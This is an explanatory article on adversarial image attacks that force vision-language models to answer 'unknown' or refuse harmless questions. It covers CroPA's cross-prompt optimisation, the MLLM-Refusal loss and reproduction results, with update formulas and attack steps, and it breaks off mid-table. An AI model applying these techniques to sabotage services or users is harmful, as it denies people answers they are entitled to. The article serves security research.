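# Images That Make Vision-Language Models Decline Every Question

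## What is a forced non-answer, and what does an attacker change to get one?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes an image and text as input and replies in text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, search scanned documents and answer questions about pictures, which is called visual question answering (VQA). Since 2024, several research groups have published methods for altering an image so that a VLM stops answering questions about it. The changes are so slight that a viewer would hardly notice them. The VLM then replies to almost any question with "unknown", "not sure" or "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request". A reply like this is called a non-answer because it gives no information about what the user asked. Some non-answers are abstentions, which state that the model does not know. Others are refusals, which state that it will not or cannot help.

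Suppose a photograph shows a street with a bus and three people at the stop, including a woman with an umbrella. A user asks a yes/no question, a counting question and a "what is" question. The first two questions in the table come from the test list in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2024), the earliest study discussed here. The photograph, the third question and all the replies are made up for illustration.

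| Question | No attack | Wrong-answer attack | Forced abstention | Forced refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can you see a bus in the image? | Yes | No | unknown | I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request. |
| How many people are captured in the image? | 3 | 7 | unknown | I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request. |
| What is the woman holding? | An umbrella | A suitcase | unknown | I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request. |

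In the last two columns the reply no longer depends on the question. Without an attack, VLMs rarely decline to answer, even when they should. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) tested eight open-source models on answerable and unanswerable questions. On average, the models answered practically all of the answerable questions and abstained on only 11.4 per cent of the unanswerable ones. When asked directly whether a question was answerable, they identified 78.0 per cent of the unanswerable ones. Repeated replies of "unknown" to easy questions would therefore be unusual for models of this kind.

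### The parts of a vision-language model

*Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes three parts that VLMs generally share. A vision encoder turns the image into an embedding, a set of number vectors that represent its content. An alignment module, or projector, converts those vectors into the format the language model takes as input. The language model then uses the converted vectors and the question to write the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

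*QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the dimensions for InstructBLIP, an open model that much of this research uses. Its encoder produces 257 vectors of 1,408 numbers each. The alignment module, a network called the Q-Former, uses the question to extract 32 vectors of 768 numbers each from the encoder's output, and a last step widens each of these to 4,096 numbers to fit the language model. Those 32 vectors are the language model's only information about the picture, so an attacker who can steer them by changing pixels doesn't need to change the language model itself.

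The alignment module is usually the smallest of the three parts, and it varies most from one model to the next. Shao and colleagues list the sizes for the four open models in their 2024 tests, several of which also appear in the other studies. Each has a language model with about 7 billion parameters, the numbers learned in training.

| Model | Vision encoder (parameters) | Alignment module (parameters) |
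|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 428 million | two-layer feed-forward network (10 million) |
| MiniGPT-4 | 1 billion | one-layer feed-forward network (23 million) |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2 billion | one-layer cross-attention (76 million) |
| InstructBLIP | 1 billion | Q-Former (186 million) |

### Why pixels and not words

An attacker could in principle tamper with either the image or the text given to a VLM. The image is the easier target because pixel values are nearly continuous. For any reply the attacker wants, a computer can work backwards through the language model, the alignment module and the encoder to find whether slightly increasing each pixel value would make that reply more or less likely. This set of directions is the gradient. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that Shao and colleagues used, has 150,528 colour values, and the attacker can adjust all of them at once. Words can't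 be changed by such small amounts, and the gradient is a poor guide to whether a replacement, such as "train" for "bus", will help. Zhang and colleagues say this is why early research on such attacks concentrated on images.

There is also a practical reason to alter the image rather than the question. Users mostly type their own questions, as Shao and colleagues point out, but they often take their images from the internet, where anyone may have altered them. In the basic version of the attack, the attacker changes only the image, not the model's parameters or the user's question.

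### How the attacker computes the change

The attacker adds a perturbation, δ, to the pixels of a clean image x, producing x + δ. To keep the change inconspicuous, the attacker sets a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most any colour value may change. Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8. Shao and colleagues used 8/255 in 2024, and Luo and colleagues used 16/255. This kind of limit spreads small changes over the whole picture. Jain, Arık and Thakur's 2026 survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, lists other limits, including one on how many values may change.

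Within the budget, the attacker repeats one update many times:

δ ← proj_ε( δ − α · sign(∇L) )

Here L is the loss, a number that is small when the model is likely to write the text the attacker wants, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the perturbation. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, for each colour value. The step size α sets how far each value moves, and proj_ε pulls back any value that exceeds the budget. Zhang and colleagues typically took 20 steps of 2/255 under a budget of 8/255. A value that moves the same way every time reaches its limit at the fourth step and stays there while other values keep changing. An image that has to work for many questions takes longer to compute, and Luo and colleagues tracked their attack for up to 1,900 steps.

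Papers use two names for this loop inconsistently. Shao and colleagues call the formula above the basic iterative method and use projected gradient descent (PGD) for a variant that steps by the actual size of the gradient instead of its sign. Luo and colleagues also use the sign but call their method PGD. Shao and colleagues compared the two variants and found similar refusal rates.

An attack is targeted or untargeted depending on the loss the attacker chooses. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks an output text in advance and lowers the loss for that text. In an untargeted attack, the attacker pushes the model away from its original reply and accepts any other reply. Attacks that force a non-answer are usually targeted, with "unknown" or a refusal sentence as the text. Luo and colleagues count a targeted attack as successful only if the reply matches the target exactly, but they count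 an untargeted attack as successful if the reply differs at all from the original. An untargeted success rate alone therefore can't distinguish wrong answers from non-answers.

The formula requires the gradient, which requires the model's parameters. An attacker who has the parameters is in the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker lacks them and must either send the model many queries or compute the image on another model and rely on transfer, meaning that the attack also works on models it wasn't optimised for. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access and 16 assume white-box access. However, in the core work on forced non-answers, Luo and colleagues and Shao and colleagues computed their images with full access to open models.

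The attacker seldom knows what the user will ask. The usual solution is to optimise the image against a set of surrogate questions and hope that it is query-agnostic, meaning that it also works for questions outside the set. Luo and colleagues added a technique called the cross-prompt attack to widen the range of questions covered.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wanted. Refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model refuses to answer. The test questions often come from VQA v2, a public dataset whose validation set has 40,504 images and 214,354 questions, each with ten human answers. The VQA score is a model's accuracy against those answers.

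### Where "none" or "don't know" comes from

The default target text in Luo and colleagues' attack is "unknown", which they chose because it is not a frequent reply in vision-language tasks. Their main comparison adds "not sure" and "I am sorry", along with phrases unrelated to declining, such as "very good" and "metaphor". An appendix adds "I cannot answer" and "I do not know". Readers may see these attacks described as making a model answer "none" or "don't know", a description Zhang and colleagues used in 2025 to distinguish that work from their own, which aims at wrong answers. The description is only partly accurate, because "don't know" is a fair paraphrase of a target in the appendix, but "none" is not among the targets.

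In *Answer It or Not?*, Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026) later tried forcing "none", "unknown" or "I am sorry" as the reply to privacy-invading questions. They obtained "none" in 87.5 per cent of cases, "unknown" in 93.0 per cent and "I am sorry" in 98.5 per cent.

The reply "none" answers "How many people are captured in the image?", though wrongly for the street photograph, but it does not answer "Can you see a bus?" *TRAPSBench* (2026), a benchmark of physics questions about videos, counts "none", "I don't know" and "cannot tell" as abstentions when the question offers two options. It counts a hesitant reply as an answer if the reply commits to one option. By the same reasoning, "none" is a non-answer only when the question cannot be answered with zero or nothing.

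### Two kinds of attack with similar names

Papers on forced non-answers sometimes use the term "denial of service", which other papers use for a different attack that exhausts a system's computing time by making its replies very long. *VIDDoS* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack, a small patch placed in the corner of a video to target models that answer questions about driving scenes. Some of these questions, such as whether the driver must take over, need only a one-word answer. In the worst case, the patch increased replies to more than 205 times their normal length and the delay to more than 15 times. Tang and colleagues designed the patch by penalising "Yes", "No" and the marker that ends a reply, so that the model would neither answer briefly nor stop. An attacker who wants a forced non-answer aims for a quick reply such as "unknown", which uses hardly any computing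 time and would count as a failure for *VIDDoS*.

Jailbreaks are more closely related to these attacks because they use the same mathematics. A jailbreak image makes a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Shao and colleagues instead induced refusals of harmless questions about harmless pictures. In their tests, LLaVA-1.5 refused no questions about clean VQA v2 images, so the refusals they later counted came from the perturbation rather than from an overcautious model. Luo and colleagues also drew the link to jailbreaking, and their method forced the model to output "bomb" or "suicide" as readily as "unknown" when those words were the target text.

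### Who would want a non-answer

In their 2024 paper, Shao and colleagues describe a company that sells a VLM and wants it to look better than a rival's. The company perturbs images and posts them on social media. The rival's model refuses to answer users' questions about these images, while the company's own model answers them normally. This scenario fits the method poorly because the attack needs the rival's parameters, which commercial services generally keep secret. Shao and colleagues call access to the parameters a practical assumption because many popular models are open, as were all four they attacked.

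A saboteur wants the service to fail, regardless of who benefits. *One Pic is All it Takes* (Shereen, Ristea and colleagues, 2025) considers an assistant that answers questions by looking up page images in a document collection. The attacker adds one altered page to the collection, either as an employee with access or as an outsider who plants a file on a website that the operator copies from. The attacker wants the assistant to answer every question, from any user, with "I will not reply to you!" This is harder than the street photograph case, because the assistant must retrieve the page before it can have any effect.

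The owner of a photograph may also want to force non-answers, as a defense. Luo and colleagues suggested in 2024 that an "unknown" image could hide details such as an address or a person's gender from automatic analysis. *Leave My Images Alone* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this its main purpose, and has the same four authors, objective and update rule as the 2024 paper on competitors. People would treat their pictures before posting them, and anyone who ran an open VLM on thousands of downloaded photographs would get refusals. White-box access is a more natural assumption here, since the owner can download the open models that such a snooper is likely to use. The 2026 tests also included two newer models, Phi-4-multimodal-instruct and Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. Bai and colleagues object that a photograph loses much of its use if a model won't answer any questions about it. They would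 have the model decline "How old is this woman?" but still answer "Is there any building?", which keeps the picture useful but gives up part of the query-agnostic aim.

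## How can one image draw "unknown" from a model whatever it is asked?

An attacker who knows the question in advance needs only the update loop described above to get the reply "unknown". It is harder to get that reply to questions the attacker has never seen. Luo and colleagues named this problem cross-prompt transferability and presented their solution, the Cross-Prompt Attack (CroPA), as a spotlight poster at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. A prompt here is any text that accompanies the image, whether a question or an instruction such as "Classify the content of this image".

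### Optimising against one prompt or several

Luo and colleagues compared CroPA with two simpler methods. In the simplest, which they call Single-P, the attacker optimises the image against one prompt:

min over δ of L( f(x + δ, q), T )

Here f is the model, q is the prompt, T is the target text "unknown", and x + δ is again the perturbed image. The loss L is the negative log-likelihood of the target, which is the negative of the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to T.

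Suppose the attacker has to choose between two perturbed versions of the street photograph with the bus and the woman holding an umbrella. The probabilities below are made up.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "unknown" for "Can you see a bus in the image?" | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Probability of "unknown" for "What is the woman holding?" | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Loss on the bus question alone | 0.11 | 0.51 |
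| Summed loss on both questions | 2.41 | 1.02 |

An attacker who optimises only on the bus question will keep version A. It works very well on that question, but a user who asks about the woman will probably still learn about the umbrella. If the attacker adds up the losses on both questions, version B has a much lower total, because the logarithm assigns a large loss to a near-failure on any one question. With version B, "unknown" is the most likely reply to both.

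The second method, Multi-P, applies this idea to a set of k prompts:

min over δ of Σᵢ L( f(x + δ, qᵢ), T ), for i = 1 to k

The k prompts are the surrogate questions.

### Changing the prompt as well as the image

Multi-P depends on a fixed list of prompts, and adding more soon stops helping. Luo and colleagues give this as their reason for developing CroPA, in which the attacker also changes the prompts while computing the image.

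A language model does not work on words directly. It first converts each token of the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers, and an attacker with access to the model can adjust those numbers slightly, just like pixel values. In CroPA the attacker adds a perturbation δᵥ to the image and a second perturbation δₜ to the embedding of the prompt, and optimises them in opposite directions:

min over δᵥ, max over δₜ, of L( f(x + δᵥ, q + δₜ), T )

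The image perturbation lowers the loss of producing "unknown", while the prompt perturbation raises it. One round goes as follows:

1. The attacker picks one prompt at random from the set and adds its current perturbation to its embedding.
2. The attacker runs the model on the perturbed image and the altered prompt, and computes the loss for "unknown".
3. The attacker updates the pixels by one step of the usual loop, which lowers the loss.
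4. In every Nth round, the attacker also moves the prompt's embedding one step in the direction that raises the loss.

Suppose version B gives "unknown" a probability of 0.6 for the question about the woman, and a change to the question's embedding cuts this to 0.3. The loss rises from 0.51 to 1.20. The next image updates have to lower the loss while the question is still altered. If they succeed, the image will probably work even better on the unaltered question, which is easier.

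The attacker updates the image N times for each update of the prompt, where N is the update interval. This keeps the prompt from changing too quickly for the image to follow. Luo and colleagues also tried a joint version with N = 1, but it needed a carefully chosen step size for the prompt. At 0.01, the loss fell for about a hundred iterations and then failed to settle. Updating the prompt less often allows larger steps and also gave better results. The overall success rate was 0.74 against 0.71 for the joint version on one model, and 0.86 against 0.80 on another.

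The attacker discards the prompt perturbation δₜ once the image is finished. The image has to work without it, because users type ordinary questions and the attacker has no access to the embeddings inside their sessions. Luo and colleagues therefore tested the image only with unaltered prompts.

The paper's pseudo-code keeps an altered copy of each prompt, but both of its gradient lines contain the original prompt. If the pseudo-code is taken literally, the altered copy would never influence the image, and CroPA would amount to Multi-P with one randomly chosen prompt per step. The min-max formula and the text put the altered prompt into the model, and only this reading fits the method's purpose and results.

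### How often the models replied "unknown"

Luo and colleagues tested three open models: OpenFlamingo-9B (an open-source version of Flamingo), BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. These are early models by now, and the OpenFlamingo version in the team's code repository, *CroPA_ICLR24* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2024), is already labelled "deprecated". The images came from MS-COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. The perturbation budget was 16/255, Multi-P and CroPA used ten prompts, and each figure is an average over three runs. Under the exact-match rule, a reply of "unknown object" would have counted as a failure.

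The test prompts fell into four groups. General questions, such as whether any boats are visible, can be asked about any photograph. Image-specific questions, taken from VQA v2, are about one particular photograph. Classification prompts call for a label, sometimes indirectly ("If this image were in a store, which aisle would it belong to?"), and captioning prompts call for a description. The table gives the success rates on OpenFlamingo for the target "unknown". The overall figure is the simple average of the four groups.

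| Method | General questions | Image-specific questions | Classification | Captioning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-P | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Multi-P | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| CroPA | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

Most of the improvement comes from using ten prompts instead of one. Altering the prompts adds another 0.12 overall, nearly all of it on questions. CroPA makes the model answer "unknown" to 98 per cent of image-specific questions, but it fails on about two thirds of caption requests.

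Not all VLMs show the weakness on captions. On BLIP-2, CroPA reached 0.84 on captioning prompts, slightly below its 0.86 on general questions and 0.90 on image-specific ones. CroPA also had the best overall results on InstructBLIP.

All these figures come from the white-box setting, with the image, the model and the budget fixed in advance. Luo and colleagues saw success rates close to zero in most tests with a different model or image.

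### More prompts, more iterations and a larger budget

An attacker can optimise the image over more prompts. Luo and colleagues tried between 1 and 100 prompts, again with "unknown" as the target. In the "fixed prompts" columns, the first row is Single-P and the others are Multi-P.

| Number of prompts | OpenFlamingo, fixed prompts | OpenFlamingo, CroPA | BLIP-2, fixed prompts | BLIP-2, CroPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
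| 1 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

With fixed prompts, the success rate stops rising at about ten prompts. CroPA continues to improve slowly, and with only five prompts it does better on both models than a hundred fixed prompts. This is the best evidence that altering the prompts does something that a longer list cannot. The first row also supports this, since altering a single starting prompt doubles the success rate on OpenFlamingo.

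In the tests by Luo and colleagues, Single-P gained little after 300 iterations, but Multi-P and CroPA were still improving after 1,000. CroPA passed an overall rate of 0.6 within 500 iterations, while Multi-P needed more than 1,000.

The perturbation budget matters more at the low end. When it was cut from 16/255 to 8/255, the limit that Shao and colleagues used for refusals, CroPA's overall rate on OpenFlamingo fell from 0.74 to 0.45, and its rate on captioning prompts fell to 0.03. At 8/255, Multi-P did better than CroPA on classification, with 0.56 against 0.48, possibly because a small perturbation is too weak to overcome the altered prompts as well as the ordinary ones. Doubling the budget from 16/255 to 32/255 raised CroPA's overall rate only to 0.75.

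Luo and colleagues also ran CroPA as an untargeted attack, in which any change of reply counts as a success, but they did not name the model. With ten prompts the overall rate was again 0.74, but on general questions it was only 0.62, compared with 0.92 for "unknown" on OpenFlamingo. The lower rate is surprising because a reply of "unknown" is nearly always a changed reply too. If the model was the same, the targeted attack worked better on general questions even for an attacker who only wanted to change the reply. A target text gives the optimisation the same goal for every prompt, whereas an untargeted attack pushes away from a different original reply each time.

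### When the user supplies example images

Users can give OpenFlamingo example images before the real one to show the model what kind of answer they expect. These examples change the context in which the model processes the attacked image. Luo and colleagues computed the attacked images without any examples, then tested them with two.

Two clean photographs in the conversation did little to restore the answers. CroPA's overall success rate fell from 0.74 to 0.70, and Multi-P's fell from 0.62 to 0.54. CroPA's rate hardly changed on image-specific questions, at 0.96. It fell from 0.34 to 0.26 on captioning prompts and rose from 0.70 to 0.76 on classification prompts.

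### Are some texts easier to force than others?

Luo and colleagues repeated the attack on OpenFlamingo with their other target texts. These are CroPA's success rates with ten prompts:

| Target text | General questions | Image-specific questions | Classification | Captioning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| metaphor | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| I am sorry | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
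| I need a new phone | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| unknown | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| very good | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| too late | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| not sure | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| I do not know | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| I cannot answer | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

"Metaphor" is easier to force than "not sure", even though "not sure" is a sensible thing to say about an unclear picture and hardly any question about a photograph has the answer "metaphor". Luo and colleagues conclude that a text's meaning, length and frequency probably do not determine how easy it is to force. Their figures support this for length, since the five-word "I need a new phone" is much easier to force than the two-word "not sure".

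The evidence that a phrase's meaning matters is thinner. Three of the five phrases that decline to answer are at the bottom of the table, but "I am sorry" is near the top, and nine texts on one model are too few to settle whether declining makes a phrase harder to force. The large gaps in the overall figures come from classification and captioning, where "not sure" scores 0.30 and 0.17 respectively. On the two groups of questions, all six texts in the paper's main comparison reach at least 0.86.

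CroPA's advantage over Multi-P also varies. It is largest for "not sure", where the overall rate rises from 0.31 to 0.55, and very small for "I do not know", where the rate rises from 0.47 to 0.49.

### Why altering the prompts helps

Luo and colleagues attribute the advantage to coverage. Each prompt corresponds to a point in embedding space, and a fixed list of prompts covers only those points. The alterations move each prompt during optimisation, so the image has to work over a wider area.

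To illustrate this, they averaged the token embeddings of each prompt into a single point and plotted the points with t-SNE, a technique for showing data with many dimensions on a flat plot. The altered prompts hardly overlapped with the original ones. In a second plot, they compared one set of prompts and its altered versions with the same set plus a second list of ordinary prompts. The ellipse they drew around the altered prompts was larger. They then looked up the vocabulary token closest to each altered embedding, and it was always the token they had started from. They infer from this that the altered prompts correspond to no readable text, so no list of ordinary sentences, however long, could cover the same area.

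The plots show that the altered prompts differ from the ordinary ones, but not that this difference makes the image work better. t-SNE keeps close neighbours together but distorts larger distances and areas, so the size of an ellipse on the plot is weak evidence about the size of a region in the original space. Users also type only readable text, so covering the gaps between readable prompts would not in itself make the image work better on their questions.

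Another possible explanation, which does not depend on area, is that altered prompts are harder than the originals, so an image that succeeds on them has a margin to spare on ordinary prompts. Luo and colleagues suggest this in an appendix, where they compare five step sizes for the prompt in the joint version of CroPA. The second-largest, 0.001, gave the highest success rate although its final loss was not the lowest. At around 500 iterations, the loss rose a little while the success rate climbed steeply. We would expect this if the altered prompts were making the task harder and the image more robust. Testing random changes of the same size to the embeddings would help separate the two explanations, because random changes also widen the area, but the attacker does not choose them to be difficult.

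### Do the results hold up?

A year later, Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) at the Indian Institute of Technology in Roorkee repeated the experiments in *Revisiting CroPA*, using the original code, settings and random seeds. They repaired errors in the code for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, and could not reach the original authors. They tested 50 images and limited replies to five tokens.

Their settings show how little the prompts change. With ten prompts, they updated the prompt perturbation once every 30 iterations during the first 300 of 1,701 iterations. After that, only the image changed. The step size for the prompt was 0.01, the same value at which the joint version had failed to converge.

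Mittal and colleagues set out to check four claims and report that they reproduced all of them. The first is that CroPA works for a variety of target texts and beats the simpler methods. These are the overall success rates on OpenFlamingo from the two studies:

| Target text | Multi-P, Luo and colleagues | CroPA, Luo and colleagues | Multi-P, Mittal and colleagues | CroPA, Mittal and colleagues |
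|---|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| I am sorry | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| not sure | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| very good | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| too late | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| metaphor | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

The rates for CroPA differ by no more than 0.05, and the order of the six texts is the same. But for four of the texts, CroPA's lead over Multi-P is smaller than in the original. For "I am sorry" it falls from 0.14 to 0.07. Mittal and colleagues ran the original authors' code, so their agreement is stronger evidence against a lucky run or a reporting error than against a quirk of that code.

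Unlike Luo and colleagues, they attribute the low classification and captioning scores to the difficulty of forcing abstract phrases with little visual content, such as "too late" and "not sure", on those prompts. For "not sure", their captioning rate was 0.001, compared with 0.17 in the original. But "metaphor" is also very abstract, and it reached 0.91 on classification and 0.58 on captioning in their own tests, so abstractness cannot fully explain the low scores.

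The second claim is that CroPA remains ahead however many prompts are used. Mittal and colleagues confirmed this for "unknown" on OpenFlamingo, where Multi-P again levelled off below CroPA.

They only partly support the third claim, that CroPA's success rate rises towards a stable value as iterations increase. The overall rate behaved as in the original, but the rates for the four groups of prompts were unstable when plotted separately. An attacker who stops at a particular iteration may therefore get an image that works well for questions but poorly for captions, or the reverse, and the overall rate would not show this.

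The fourth claim concerns the two example images. CroPA again did better than Multi-P, with an overall rate of 0.66 against 0.57. CroPA's rate was 0.77 without examples, so it fell by more than Luo and colleagues saw. Almost all of the fall comes from captioning, where CroPA's rate dropped from 0.42 to 0.03, while its rate on image-specific questions stayed at 0.99. Example images may therefore hinder the attack when the user wants a caption but make no difference when the user asks a specific question.

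Mittal and colleagues also report that perturbing 50 images took more than six hours on a graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory, or over seven minutes per image. That is manageable for an attacker with a single picture, but the time adds up for anybody who wants to treat a whole photo album.

### Attempts to improve the attack

Mittal and colleagues propose three changes to CroPA, the first of which is a different starting point. Luo and colleagues start from random noise, although their pseudo-code starts from the clean image. Mittal and colleagues instead use Stable Diffusion XL to generate a picture from the target text, then adjust the photograph within the budget until the vision encoder's output for it resembles the output for the generated picture. CroPA then starts from the adjusted photograph. The extra step takes 20 to 25 seconds per image.

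On BLIP-2 this raised the average success rate for "bomb", "very good" and "too late" from 0.84 to 0.91. The gain was greatest on captioning, where the rate for "bomb" rose from 0.70 to 0.94. The published comparison is unreliable for the two non-answers tested. The new method reaches 0.90 for "unknown" and 0.95 for "I am sorry", but the Multi-P and ordinary CroPA figures beside them match the paper's OpenFlamingo figures to the fourth decimal, so they appear to belong to the wrong model. Luo and colleagues had already obtained 0.86 for "unknown" on BLIP-2 with ordinary CroPA and ten prompts. Compared with that result, the new starting point adds about 0.04, not the 0.13 in the published table. It is also unclear what a picture of "unknown" should contain, whereas an image generator can easily draw a bomb.

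The second change adds a term to the loss. A vision encoder divides an image into patches and passes information between them through attention, in which "value vectors" hold the content of each patch. Mittal and colleagues steer the photograph's value vectors towards those of a generated picture of the target. Their printed formula has the wrong sign and rewards a difference between the two sets of vectors, but their pseudo-code rewards similarity, as they describe. The overall success rate rose from 0.84 to 0.97 on BLIP-2 and from 0.82 to 0.93 on OpenFlamingo. The only target was "bomb", so the experiment did not directly test abstentions or apologies.

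The same tests with "bomb" included a rival cross-prompt method from 2024, the Context Injection Attack, which changes the image to insert the target words into both the visual and the textual context. It reached 0.42 on BLIP-2 and 0.44 on OpenFlamingo, about half the rate of ordinary CroPA. There are few other methods to compare CroPA with. *GhostPrompt* (July 2026), which studies the reverse problem of finding one text that works with many images, cites only CroPA and the Context Injection Attack as earlier work on cross-prompt transferability in VLMs.

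The third change is to compute a single perturbation for many photographs while mixing parts of different pictures. This made the shared perturbation more effective, but still much less effective than one computed for a single image. *CroPA++*, a conference paper, presents the same three changes and tests them on the same four models, so it adds little independent support. It lists sensitivity to the starting point and heavy computation among the practical limits of cross-prompt attacks.

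## How can an image make a model refuse harmless questions?

VLM assistants usually learn in training to refuse harmful requests, often with a short apology. An attacker can use such an apology as the target text instead of "unknown". In July 2024, Shao and colleagues published a method for this called MLLM-Refusal (MLLM stands for "multimodal large language model", their term for a VLM). They describe it as the first method that makes a model refuse safe prompts, meaning those with a harmless image and question. Luo and colleagues had already made models output "I am sorry" and "I cannot answer", but only as two examples in a list of arbitrary target texts.

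In the 2024 paper, the attacker is a company that wants a rival's model to refuse questions (effectiveness), its own model to keep answering them (locality), and viewers not to notice the change to the image (stealthiness). Shao and colleagues use the loss to make the attack effective and a limit on the perturbation's size to make it stealthy, but their formula doesn't enforce locality. They expect locality because models' alignment modules differ, and their tests on models they had not attacked support this.

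### The refusal sentence and the surrogate questions

Shao and colleagues collected ten refusal sentences with GPT-4's help and drew one at random for each image. Nine are variations on "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request", and the other is "Sorry, I can't provide that information." One sentence appears twice, so only nine are distinct. They varied the sentences to make the attack harder to spot, since a user might become suspicious if every altered picture produced the same apology.

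The attacker also needs surrogate questions. Shao and colleagues distinguish three types, according to how much the attacker knows about what users will ask.

| Type of surrogate question | What the attacker knows | Number used | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | The question itself | 1 | "Who is the artist of this image?" |
| Similar | The subject of the question | 10 | "What is prohibited for pedestrians on the white sign?" |
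| General | Nothing | 50 | "What is happening in this image?" |

A language model writes the similar and general questions. For the similar ones, the attacker gives it an example, such as "What are pedestrians asked not to do on the white sign?", and asks for ten rewordings. For the general ones, the attacker asks it to imagine someone uploading an image and list what that person might ask. This request doesn't describe a particular image, so the attacker can reuse the list for many images.

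### From a sentence to a loss

A refusal sentence is several tokens long, and the model's choice of each one depends on the image, the question and the tokens already written. The probability of the whole sentence R, with tokens t₁ to tᵣ, is therefore a product:

p(R | x + δ, q) = p(t₁ | x + δ, q) × p(t₂ | x + δ, q, t₁) × … × p(tᵣ | x + δ, q, t₁, …, tᵣ₋₁)

Suppose the refusal sentence has ten tokens. If each has a probability of 0.9, the whole sentence has a probability of only 0.35. At 0.99 per token, the total rises to 0.90, but a single token at 0.1 brings it down to 0.09 even if the other nine stay at 0.99. The opening is probably the hardest part to force, because a model would hardly ever start its answer to a harmless question about an umbrella with an apology. After "I'm sorry, I can't assist with", there are few likely ways to finish the sentence.

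Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per token. This sum is the cross-entropy loss, the same quantity as the negative log-likelihood in CroPA:

L = −log p(t₁ | x + δ, q) − … − log p(tᵣ | x + δ, q, t₁, …, tᵣ₋₁)

The attacker already knows the target sentence, so each update of the image takes all of it into account without waiting for the model to write each token. In 2023, Bagdasaryan and colleagues published a method for hiding instructions in images that optimises towards one token at a time. For a sentence of r tokens, it needs r updates where MLLM-Refusal needs one.

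### Averaging probabilities or adding losses

The 2024 paper states the attacker's aim in two ways. The first formula looks for the perturbation with the highest average probability of refusal across the surrogate questions. The second looks for the lowest average cross-entropy loss, which Shao and colleagues prefer because it is smoother and easier to optimise. They present the second formula as a rewriting of the first, but the two can favour different images. Here are two altered versions of the street photograph, with made-up probabilities:

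| | Version C | Version D |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of refusal for "Can you see a bus in the image?" | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Probability of refusal for "What is the woman holding?" | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average probability | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Summed log loss | 1.20 | 1.02 |

Version C has the higher average probability, but version D has the lower loss. If version C's 0.3 fell to 0.01, its average probability would drop only to about 0.5, while its loss would rise to 4.6.

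The better version for the attacker depends on how the model chooses its reply. If the model always gives the most likely reply, version D makes it refuse both questions, while version C may well let it reveal the umbrella. If the model picks replies at random in proportion to their probabilities, version C produces slightly more refusals on average (1.3 out of two, against 1.2), but all its failures are on the question about the woman. The log loss therefore better suits an attacker who wants refusals whatever the user asks.

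The substitution also does little harm to the original aim, because a low average loss guarantees a high average probability. The converse does not hold, but the two aims coincide if the optimisation succeeds on every surrogate question.

### Running the optimisation

The attacker starts with no perturbation. Each iteration draws a few surrogate questions at random (a mini-batch), averages the loss over them and updates the pixels by one step of the usual loop. Unlike CroPA, MLLM-Refusal leaves the questions unaltered, so it closely resembles Multi-P with a longer target text and, in the general case, more prompts.

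With similar or general questions, the attacker stops early if the loss stays below 0.001 for 30 iterations in a row. By then the model typically gives the refusal sentence a probability of about 99.9 per cent on the surrogate questions. Further iterations would mostly fit the image more closely to those questions.

On LLaVA-1.5, Shao and colleagues needed 10.2 minutes of GPU time per image with an exact question and 45.6 minutes with similar or general ones. At the slower rate, 100 images would take 76 hours on one GPU.

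### How often the models refused

The 2024 tests covered LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Qwen-VL-Chat and InstructBLIP, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Shao and colleagues took 100 image-question pairs from each of four datasets: VQA v2, GQA (questions that require reasoning about a scene), TextVQA (questions about text in a picture) and CelebA (celebrity faces). They asked each question three times and used GPT-4 to judge whether the reply was a refusal.

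The average refusal rate was 0.93 with exact surrogate questions, 0.92 with similar ones and 0.88 with general ones. Knowing the user's question word for word therefore raises the refusal rate by only five percentage points over knowing nothing about it.

Shao and colleagues also adapted two earlier methods to produce refusals and compared them on LLaVA-1.5 with VQA v2:

| Method | Exact | Similar | General |
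|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Jailbreak method of Qi and colleagues, adapted | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
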